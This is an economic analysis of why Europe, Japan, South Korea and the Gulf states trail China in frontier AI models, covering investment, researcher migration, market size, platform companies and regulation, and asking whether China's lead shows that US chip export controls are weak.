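Investors put money where they expect returns, which depend on whether a company can hire good researchers and sell what they build. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic study of AI growth and renewable energy, treats a region's total AI investment as a proxy for the market opportunity that investors anticipate. On this view, Europe lacks capital largely because of weaknesses in talent and markets.

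Japan fits this view well. Its AI companies raised $1.1 billion in 2025, yet Japan clearly has investors with money for AI. The largest, SoftBank, chose to invest in the United States, where it is a partner in the Stargate project. The UAE's investments abroad are weaker evidence, because Washington made some of them a condition of selling chips.

The latest annualised revenue figures in Stanford HAI's report are $25 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion for Anthropic and $400 million for Mistral. OpenAI's revenue is about 62 times Mistral's, which is not far from the 51 to 1 ratio in generative AI investment. Investing in proportion to sales could therefore produce roughly the actual distribution of money.

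But those sales are partly a result of earlier investment. OpenAI could sell a better product because it had already spent billions on compute, and the sales then helped it raise more money. Capital, talent and customers reinforce one another, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* offers slight evidence that money comes first in part of this cycle, since countries with more venture capital in one year tended to have a higher AI hiring index the next. The result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048) and disappears when the analysis uses industries instead of countries or leaves out the adjustments for country and year.

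China is again the exception. Z.ai's annualised revenue was $53 million, about an eighth of Mistral's, but its GLM-5.3 outscores Mistral Large 4. Chinese developers evidently found money or computing power that their sales could not have paid for. Government funds that pursue national goals as well as profit can provide either. This suggests that European governments could also fund investments that expected returns alone would not justify, though they would risk paying for models that nobody wants.

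Europe's shortage of capital may be a root cause of its lag or the result of something else. The comparison with China holds either way, because the United States did not deny Europe chips. The distinction does matter when dividing Europe's lag among its causes. If a shortage of researchers discourages investors, and less investment means fewer chips, then subtracting separate amounts for talent and capital counts part of the effect twice.

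Adjusting China's results for its low private investment risks understating the damage done by the controls, because the controls may be part of the reason investment is low. Investors may avoid a Chinese laboratory because they doubt that it can get enough chips.

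## Talent and where it works

Europe has much less money for AI than the United States, but it isn't obviously short of qualified people. Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026) cites a mapping in which Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States and nearly three times as many per head as China. By that measure, a lack of talent could hardly explain why Chinese models beat European ones. Other measures put China well ahead of Europe because they count different people.

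### Who counts as talent

The broadest counts include everyone with the training to work on AI. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) uses public career profiles to follow more than 1.6 million technical professionals. It separates software and data staff, who may use basic machine learning, from researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models. Germany has more than 75,000 software and data staff but only about 17,000 researchers and engineers. The study leaves out China's workforce because few people there use the platforms that supply the profiles.

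Narrower counts cover leading researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. MacroPolo calls these researchers "top-tier" and treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It also reports on a "most elite" group, roughly the top 2%.

The smallest group is people who have carried out a frontier training run. They have dealt with problems that appear only when thousands of chips work on one model for weeks, and few places offer that experience. None of these studies counts them by country. The closest substitute is a list of the 31 researchers named on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. The Hoover Institution calls them the company's Key Team.

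### Where researchers study and where they work

Stanford HAI publishes a count of leading AI authors and inventors compiled by the data company Zeki, which identifies them by their research, datasets and models. The count excludes China.

| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net arrivals, 12-month average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
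| UK | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0.0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| UAE | 3,090 | +2.6 |

The United States has 65 people who publish or invent in AI per 100,000 residents, compared with 58 in Germany, 50 in the UK and 27 in France. By this count, Europe's advantage in the mapping that Euronews cites disappears, at least for its three largest AI workforces.

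The figures for Japan and South Korea are probably too low. South Korea received about 7,400 AI patents in 2024 alone, more than the number of people counted there. The United States had about 14 people counted for every AI patent it received that year. Korean companies may patent small inventions more readily, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Studies of NeurIPS authors include China and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for 675 authors from 2019 and some of the results for 2022.

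| | First degree, 2019 | First degree, 2022 | Workplace, 2019 | Workplace, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | – | 59% | 42% |
| China | 29% | 47% | 11% | 28% |
| Europe | 17% | – | 10% | – |

The gap between the share of leading researchers who studied in a place and the share who work there is a rough measure of its net loss. In 2019 the share working in China was 62% below the share who had studied there, compared with 41% for Europe. By 2022 China's gap had fallen to 40%, about the same as Europe's in 2019, but China was drawing on a much larger pool. Emigration alone therefore can't explain why Europe fell behind China.

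The ranking changes again for the most elite researchers. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reports that in 2022 about 12% of top AI talent worked in China, 8% in continental Europe, 8% in the UK and a majority in the United States. These figures must refer to MacroPolo's top 2%, since 28% of top-tier authors worked in China. Continental Europe and the UK together therefore had more of the very best researchers than China. The report's 47% figure for China is the share of top-tier researchers who took their first degree there, not the share who worked there.

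China has gained ground since. AI World analyzed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, Stanford HAI found American authors on 46, Chinese authors on 41 and British authors on 9. But papers are becoming a worse guide to who builds frontier models. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only 6 of the 2024 group, while its share of notable models grew. Author counts increasingly miss staff at laboratories that keep their methods secret, and many of those laboratories are American.

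The NeurIPS sample is too small to use for the Gulf. MacroPolo warns that it contains fewer than 35 top-tier researchers for the whole Middle East.

### Europe's researchers and their American employers

Many European researchers work for American companies, some without leaving Europe. Google owns DeepMind in London and has a large office in Zurich, and Meta has a research laboratory in Paris. Surveys based on residence count their staff as European, though the models they help build are American. No published figure shows how many people this involves, so the share of the European workforce available to European developers is unknown.

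Euronews reports a substantial net outflow of senior AI professionals from Europe, with most of those who leave going to the United States, the UK or the Gulf. According to Negele and colleagues, EU employers have fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, although software and data staff are in surplus. The shortage is therefore concentrated among the people a frontier laboratory needs most. Those who remain are spread across many small hubs, which makes it harder to assemble a large team in one city.

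The outflow to the United States may have ended. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, slightly more tech workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, mostly because fewer Europeans are going. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The change will take years to matter much. If Zeki's averages are monthly, the United States gained about 300 people net in 2025, or 0.14% of its total.

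Science|Business also reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65% in Germany in 2025 and fell by 45% in France. Changes that large in one year are hard to believe, and the article warns that the method may account for some of them. Even if they are real, they are weak evidence about model development, because Europe's leading model developer is French although Zeki counts more than twice as many people in Germany as in France.

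### Mistral

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 to build large models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the Llama family of open-weight models. All three had already worked on large models for American companies.

Mistral raised money quickly, at first from American investors. The table lists four of its funding rounds, using figures from its law firm, Orrick (2026), and from Sacra, which researches private companies.

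| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) |

Mistral's latest round raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It was the largest ever for a European technology company and exceeded what all of Europe's generative AI companies together raised in 2025. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, co-led the round (TNW, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

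Mistral Large 4, which still trailed the best American and Chinese models, came out only a month later, too soon to have benefited much. The company plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral’s Mensch warns Europe of ‘leftovers’ if it quits frontier AI*. If the leading developers' compute grows at the 4.6-fold rate used earlier, Mistral would gain about two months on them:

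*12 × ln(6 ÷ 4.6) ÷ ln(4.6) ≈ 2.1 months*

Staff numbers are less certain. AgentWiki, a weak source, gives about 350 employees in September 2025, many of them recruited from Meta's Llama team.

Mistral's history suggests that a few experienced people in Europe can raise money within months but, at least until recently, could not raise enough to keep up with the frontier. Mistral could always legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so its first three years are about the closest Europe has to a test of what talent can do with access to chips but limited capital.

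### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek drew mainly on people trained in China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* examined the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. It could establish affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

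In Hoover's update, 80 of the researchers had held an American affiliation, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further than this evidence allows when it describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China. Those 80 were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. In the earlier study, most of the 49 researchers who had held a US research position stayed a year or less.

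The Key Team may be more international than the company as a whole. Only 10 of its 31 members (32%) are known to have had entirely Chinese careers. The other 21 have either experience abroad or gaps in their records, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about claims that China no longer needs foreign training for its top talent.

Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. The company's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the October leaderboard. Yang was one of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 whose careers Sheehan and Zhuang traced. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only 10, including Yang, had moved to Chinese ones. The United States lost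 few of these researchers to China, but no European company has matched the laboratory Yang built.

### The case that talent explains China's lead

China trained nearly half of the top-tier researchers in the 2022 sample, and more of them were staying than before. A country with that many good researchers can staff several strong laboratories. In October 2026, eight Chinese developers had models that outscored Mistral's best, while Europe had no second developer near Mistral. Having so many teams also makes China more likely to have at least one that makes an unusually good decision, which helps it in a ranking by best model. Brookings goes further, arguing that home-trained talent, not chips or subsidies, is the core of the competition between the United States and China.

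Submissions for NeurIPS 2022 closed before the chip controls began, so the controls did not cause the rise in China's share between 2019 and 2022. Talent is therefore a confounder, and its rapid growth in China makes parallel trends with Europe unlikely.

But the talent numbers do not predict the ranking of the comparison countries very well. South Korea has about an eighth as many people as Germany in Zeki's count but much better models. Germany would probably still have more people even if the true Korean figure were several times higher. The UAE has half as many as Japan, yet it had a model on the October leaderboard and Japan had none. Europe and the UK also started the boom with more of the most elite researchers than China, so a shortage of brilliant individuals does not convincingly explain Europe's position. A shortage of large, experienced teams is a more plausible explanation, but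 companies need money and chips to form them.

### Researchers follow compute and pay

SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation* lists higher salaries and access to advanced resources among the reasons AI graduates leave European universities for technology companies. The same incentives draw researchers from one country to another. An engineer who wants to train a frontier model has many possible employers in California and very few in Europe, however good European universities are.

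China can keep its AI researchers partly because its companies have spent heavily on AI, creating opportunities to do leading research there. Sheehan told KrASIA that by 2025 researchers had many chances to work at the forefront in China, whereas five or ten years earlier they had to move to the United States to do the best AI research.

The Gulf states have tried to buy talent directly. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* ranks the UAE among the top three destinations for AI talent, and Pal and colleagues found that a third of its AI workforce had trained in India. But Zeki's 12-month average shows a net gain of fewer than three people for the UAE, and the country's total is still small. The Gulf states can recruit researchers with money, but apparently not enough within a few years to match a large country that trains its own.

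A brain drain does not explain why Japan and South Korea trail. Japan's net flow is zero, and South Korea loses fewer than two people on the same measure. Their researchers mostly stay, so the more likely problems are that there are too few of them and that their employers don't give them enough to work with.

### Whether chip shortages push researchers out of China

If compute attracts researchers, the chip controls could drive some away from China. A researcher in Beijing who has to wait weeks for chips might take a job in California instead. Talent would then be one way the controls work, as well as a rival explanation for China's results.

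Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls lower China's score by 15 points, 10 because its laboratories have fewer chips and 5 because some of its best researchers leave. An analyst who adjusts for talent by comparing China with a country that has the same number of researchers today would find only the 10 points and miss the 5 that the controls also caused.

There is no sign of a large exodus of AI talent from China. Pal and colleagues found that the share of the AI workforce with Chinese first degrees fell between 2024 and 2025 from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, from 6.2% to 4.5% in France and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. Unless the data changed, the American decline seems more likely to reflect a fall in the number of Chinese-trained people than growth in other groups alone. The share with Indian degrees did rise in the United States, but if the number of Chinese-trained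 people there had stayed constant, the American AI workforce would have had to grow by 38% in a year to lower their share that much.

The chip controls may still have had a smaller effect. American visa restrictions and suspicion of Chinese scientists push researchers towards China while the controls may push them away, and the statistics show only the net result. Without the controls, even more researchers might have returned. Better access to chips may be why some of the 87 researchers stayed in the United States, but around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates had historically stayed anyway.

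Comparisons of these places can partly account for talent by adjusting for the talent each had before October 2022, when the controls could not yet have affected it. The 2022 NeurIPS figures allow this for China and, more roughly, for Europe, but not for the Gulf. They show that China began the period with more top-tier researchers than Europe. They can't separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of the money Chinese companies were already spending on AI, and they omit any later effects of the controls on the workforce.

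The careers of individual researchers at Chinese laboratories, before and after chips became scarce, would give better evidence. Hoover's records of DeepSeek staff have the right kind of detail, but the company was founded in 2023, so they can't show how its staff compared before the controls. Records from Alibaba or Tencent, which had large AI teams well before 2022, would be more useful.

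## Ecosystem and market size

A laboratory with enough chips, money and researchers also needs customers, or backers who expect it to find some. Market size is the revenue a laboratory could earn in its own country. The ecosystem is the cloud companies, internet platforms, investors and business customers that turn revenue and research into large training runs. A country can have one without the other. Japan has more than 120 million fairly prosperous consumers but no cloud company comparable to Amazon or Alibaba. Chinese consumers pay little for AI, but several Chinese internet companies train large models and run them in their own data centres.

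### Training as a fixed cost

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. Negele and colleagues describe training as a risky expense that a company must bear before it earns any revenue, whereas it pays for answering users' questions as they arrive. In the following example, which uses invented figures, two laboratories spend the same amount on training and differ only in their number of customers.

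| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Paying customers | 100 million | 10 million |
| Yearly price per customer | $100 | $100 |
| Yearly cost of serving a customer | $60 | $60 |
| Training cost per customer | $10 | $100 |
| Result after one year | $3 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

The number of customers a laboratory needs to break even within a year is:

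*customers needed = training cost ÷ (price − cost of serving a customer)*

Here that is 25 million. The laboratory in the small market could spend up to $400 million on training without making a loss, while its rival could spend up to $4 billion. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in compute used earlier, having a tenth of the compute is equivalent to a delay of about 18 months. The lag in capability would be shorter, because the smaller laboratory can use today's algorithms, which the leaders did not have 18 months ago. At the combined growth rate of nearly 14-fold a year, the lag would be about ten months.

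Competition makes things worse for the smaller laboratory, because once its rival has recovered its training costs in its home market, the rival can profit from selling abroad at any price above $60.

Expenses were two to three times revenue at Anthropic and at two Chinese AI laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Investors pay the difference because they expect much larger sales later, so the expected market may matter more than the current one. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

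### South Korea's national competition

South Korea is rich, could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout the US controls on China, and makes much of the memory in those chips. But its memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply Nvidia and other chip designers, and their profits help Korean AI developers only if the owners decide to spend them on Korean AI. Samsung spent some of its money on a French developer, Mistral, whose latest funding round it led.

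In 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to develop models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the first five teams. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and Motif joined later. The science ministry eliminated Motif in August, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Nine days later, the ministry published the full scores at Motif's request. The scores in the table come from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* by 최, 안 and 서 (2026).

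| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results but came last, mainly because of the user evaluation. South Korea withdrew this support from the team, whose model had just ranked tenth in the world. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Those are reasonable criteria for choosing a model for Korean businesses and public services, but odd ones for pursuing frontier AI.

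The state's contribution was also small. Lee reports that the state provided around 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and planned about 1,000 for the second half, but it is unclear whether those numbers are per team or in total. Even if each team got 1,000, Washington allowed the UAE's G42 to buy 35 times as many chips of the same generation. A team's 1,000 chips would equal at least 2,000 H100s, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about two months. At two dollars per H100-hour, they would be worth about $35 million a year.

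LG and SK Telecom could afford far more than that. They are less certain to earn it back, because South Korea has only about 52 million people and American laboratories compete for them freely. The teams seem aware of the problem of scale. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) quotes a head of LG AI Research who considers much larger models unavoidable, since small ones cannot close the gap with the big foreign companies. SK Telecom's new model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion. Upstage plans to reach users through Daum, a Korean web portal, and to add other Asian languages, which would give it a larger market.

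Naver is the Korean company most like Alibaba, with a search engine, online shopping and its own cloud business. Its HyperCLOVA X models specialise in Korean, and business customers can adapt them with their own data, according to Axios. Foreign companies may therefore find the models hard to copy, but few people outside South Korea need them. When Naver was eliminated, the competition lost the company best placed to combine a model, a cloud and many users.

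Two final winners are due in early 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026). In August the government was considering a separate programme for frontier-level models, which might absorb or replace the competition.

South Korea had the skill to build good models, but no company there was willing to risk billions of dollars on a single one, and the government divided a modest supply of chips among several teams. A small home market would discourage such an investment, though the Korean evidence alone cannot show that this was the reason.

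### Japan

South Korea has several models with competitive scores and Japan has none, so the size of the home market does not determine the ranking. Japan's economy is more than twice as large as South Korea's, it has far more speakers of its national language, and its companies were equally free to buy chips.

Axios names three main Japanese developers. Preferred Networks makes the PLaMo models and sells specialised versions for finance, health care and manufacturing. Rakuten, an online retailer that also owns a bank, builds models mainly for Japanese speakers. Sakana AI, founded by former Google researchers, offers Fugu Ultra, a system that uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. Sakana says the system can match Anthropic's Mythos.

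All three approaches keep the fixed cost down. A specialised model can succeed without matching the frontier in everything, and a system that combines other companies' models leaves those companies to pay for most of the training. This makes commercial sense for a company with mainly Japanese customers. But because none of the three has chosen to buy a great many chips and try to reach the frontier, Japan offers little evidence of what happens when a company there does so. A high score for Fugu Ultra would owe much to American training, just as K2 Think's results owe much to Alibaba's.

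Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing power for model developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. The programme supports many companies and universities, which helps build expertise but does little to produce one very large training run. Private investors could have paid for such a run, but SoftBank preferred to invest in the United States, where it could expect more customers.

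The number of AI companies is a poor measure of an ecosystem, because many small companies that build applications on other people's models are no substitute for one that can pay for a frontier training run. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) reports a Chinese government institute's count that ranks the UK, India and Canada third to fifth, with South Korea outside the top five. But neither the UK nor Canada has a domestically owned model as good as South Korea's best.

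### Europe's divided market

The EU has about 450 million people, more than the United States, so its AI labs should have plenty of potential customers. Negele and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents in Europe and 82% in North America said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Eurostat, using a stricter measure, found that only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024, ranging from 4% in Romania to 24% in Denmark. International comparisons are difficult because the surveys ask different questions, but these figures do not suggest that a lack of demand is Europe's main problem.

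Much of Europe's AI spending goes to American suppliers. Three American companies hold roughly 70% of Europe's cloud market. A German manufacturer that already stores its data with Microsoft can add Microsoft's AI services without changing supplier, and its payments help fund AI training in the United States. Negele and colleagues accept that American clouds give European developers an immediate and effective way to get computing power. But they warn that relying on these clouds also strengthens the American companies' position and leaves Europeans exposed when capacity is short.

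Europe's savings are divided as well. EU pension assets were about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States and 100% in the UK, and a few member states hold most of them. Pension funds can wait years for a return, so they suit slow, risky investments such as a frontier laboratory. About 30% of Europe's start-ups worth more than $1 billion moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States, where they could raise more money.

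Energy prices, another common explanation, have little effect on the total cost of compute. Industrial electricity in the EU cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023, but hardware accounts for most of the cost of compute, so the total varies little between countries, as Lokshin found. Delay is probably the bigger problem. Connections between the national grids are often congested, and approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average, according to Negele and colleagues. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will grow about 450-fold over those 48 months. European developers can still rent chips elsewhere, so slow permits limit Europe's data centres more than its models.

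### How much regulation explains

Critics of European regulation have a reasonable case on data. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, restricts companies from training AI on data they collected for another service. People can also ask a company to erase their data, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on it. In June 2024 Meta paused AI training in the EU after complaints from an Austrian privacy group and pressure from the Irish regulator. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. China has one whose text resembles the GDPR, but Negele and colleagues describe lighter scrutiny for its domestic champions and state-mandated data sharing among them.

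There are also good reasons to doubt that regulation explains most of Europe's lag. Mistral developed its models under these rules, and in October 2026 it had the best model from outside the United States and China. Japan's copyright law has expressly allowed most AI training on copyrighted works since 2019, yet Japanese developers are further behind than European ones. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when Europe already trailed. The prospect of the law could have put investors off earlier, but that effect would be hard to separate from their many other reasons to prefer California.

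Strict privacy expectations can even help a European laboratory. Axios describes Mistral's appeal to companies that want to use AI without handing their data to American firms. Privacy law may also matter less as developers train more on synthetic data, which AI models produce and filter. But making this data takes a lot of compute, which again puts European developers at a disadvantage.

Regulation has probably deprived European developers of some data and slowed their work somewhat. Repealing it would not give them a cloud company with a customer base like Microsoft's or a pension system with savings on the scale of America's.

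### China's large and protected market

China's market is large and partly closed to American competitors. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao now has about 380 million users a month, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. The Information reported that by 2023 the government was blocking OpenAI, Google and other American internet services, which left domestic companies to compete for Chinese users. Korean and Japanese developers don't have this protection from American competitors.

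Allen testified in 2025 that China's home market gives its chipmakers economies of scale that South Korea and Taiwan could reach only through exports. He argued that Nvidia's strength elsewhere does not guarantee it a lead in China, where local chipmakers also get a great deal of government support. Chan (2026) reports in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese companies' chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. These figures fit Allen's view, but the controls themselves probably gave Chinese chipmakers many of those customers.

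Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the West can keep its lead across the AI industry only by pooling allied demand and production to reach "China scale". A pooled market would help Korean or French laboratories only if the allies bought those laboratories' models instead of American ones.

Both chipmakers and AI laboratories have large fixed costs, so Allen's argument could apply to models too. But that depends on how much Chinese customers pay for them, and so far they pay little. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined. The breakdown below shows annualised revenue around September 2026 and comes from 张's account of Epoch's report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

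| Company | AI revenue ($ billions a year) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba leave out a good deal because they mainly cover sales of access to models. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because, as Epoch AI explains, Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Neither problem is likely to explain a tenfold gap. Rhodium Group found almost the same ratio for seven companies, including the video platform Kuaishou, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

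Revenue also overstates what Chinese laboratories have left for training. Rhodium estimates gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, at about 65% for Anthropic and 26% for Z.ai, according to ifeng. Anthropic earns about 36 times as much revenue as Z.ai, but has about 90 times as much left after those costs.

### Why so many users bring in so little

Chinese users are about as willing to subscribe as users elsewhere, but prices are lower. About 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT that year. MiniMax's video generator starts at about 55 yuan (around $8), while ChatGPT Plus costs $20.

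Open weights reduce revenue further, because anyone with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, and by the next day 12 other companies were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use of the model grew. Epoch estimates, as 张 reports, that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The market for Chinese laboratories' models is therefore much larger than their accounts suggest, but other companies collect most of the money.

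Some of the start-ups depend heavily on foreign customers. MiniMax earns about 61% of its revenue abroad, Moonshot more than half and Z.ai around 40%, according to Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). For them, China's protected market is only part of the explanation. Korean and French laboratories could sell to the same foreign customers if their models were as good or as cheap.

The timing also counts against revenue as the source of China's lead. Fortune (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at just $106 million, and Chinese laboratories were already ahead of Mistral by then. Their sales took off only afterwards. Huxiu estimates that annualised revenue for China's main model companies rose from $4 billion in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion in August 2026. Good models seem to have brought in the customers, at least at first.

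### The platform companies

China's large internet companies can pay for AI without earning much from it directly. Chinese companies will spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, compared with roughly $800 billion for data centres in the United States. That is about 17% of the American figure, although the leading Chinese companies have only 10% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two comparisons cover different sets of companies, but they suggest that Chinese investment depends less on selling models than American investment does.

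AI can increase the platforms' profits from their other businesses. For example, ByteDance's video model makes short dramas much cheaper to produce, and the producers then buy advertising on ByteDance's apps to find an audience. AI also brings customers to the cloud businesses. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% in a year. A rival that sells only models would not earn any of this income.

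The platforms support start-ups as well as competing with them. Rhodium Group describes the start-ups as major customers for the platforms' computing power. Caixin Global (2025) reported at the end of 2025 that the platforms were driving most start-ups out of consumer apps and into specialised services. Despite this pressure, Moonshot and Z.ai built models that outscore Mistral's.

Manufacturing may give China another advantage. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models spread quickly through Chinese factories and logistics networks, where their use generates data to improve them further. This data should help most with robots and industrial systems, and is a less convincing explanation for scores on coding and general knowledge.

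No comparison country has a group of platform companies like China's. Naver and Rakuten are similar but much smaller, and American companies hold most of Europe's cloud market. These differences fit the ranking better than market size does. They explain how China could lead while its laboratories earned very little, and why Japan's larger economy did not put it ahead of South Korea. China's platforms predate the October 2022 export controls, so they are another confounder in any comparison between China and these countries.

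Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) more than they brought in during the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group considers finance a constraint on Chinese AI alongside the shortage of chips, and notes that the platforms' main businesses depend on household spending, which is growing more slowly. But Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had difficulty getting chips, while Alibaba could design its own chips and had more access to data centres abroad.

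A chip shortage can also reduce revenue. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, leaving less than 30% for paying customers. When it raised some prices threefold to twelvefold in 2026, use of its models did not fall noticeably. Z.ai doubled its average price while use grew more than fortyfold. Huxiu reads this as proof of real demand, and better models would explain much of it, but companies also raise prices when they cannot serve everyone who wants to buy. The controls may therefore partly explain low revenue as well as low investment.

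## Does China's lead over these countries show that the controls are weak?

China's best models beat those of every comparison country, although the United States has restricted China's chip supply since October 2022 and left most of the others free to buy. Anyone who concludes from this that the controls are weak is relying on an argument like the following:

1. The United States denied China advanced AI chips.
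2. It did not deny them to the comparison countries.
3. China's models are better than theirs.
4. Without the denial, China would have done about as well as those countries did.
5. The denial has therefore cost China little.

Some people conclude that the controls are weak for other reasons. Chatham House points to smuggling and better algorithms. Christopher Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, relies on benchmark scores. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes American supporters of looser rules, who insist that withholding older chips accomplishes nothing while China builds its own. None of these arguments relies on a comparison with Europe or Japan. The five steps above reconstruct what someone who does rely on that comparison has to assume.

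The first three premises are roughly true. The controls only partly denied China advanced chips, since Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a near equivalent of the H100, until October 2023. The Gulf states needed licences for much of the period, and some Korean and Emirati models get part of their scores from Chinese model weights. China's record under loose controls is also poor evidence of how it would fare under a strict ban.

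### The premise about China without the controls

Premise 4 is much harder to defend. Taken literally, it implies more than that the controls are weak. If China would only have matched Europe without the controls, and it beats Europe with them, then the controls must have improved China's models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) comes close to this view, suggesting that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. But someone who believes only that the controls do little harm needs a weaker premise, that China's lead over these countries would not have been much larger without them.

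On the October 2026 leaderboard, China's best model was 20 points ahead of France's. If the controls left France's score unchanged, then:

*cost of the controls to China = China's lead over France without them − 20 points*

China leads France by 20 points on the leaderboard, but that lead alone doesn't show how much the controls have held China back. If China would have had the same lead without the controls, they had no effect on it. If China would have matched the best American model, it would have led France by 33 points, and the controls reduced its lead by 13 points, which is its whole gap to the United States. Deciding between these cases requires an estimate of how well China would have done without the controls, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

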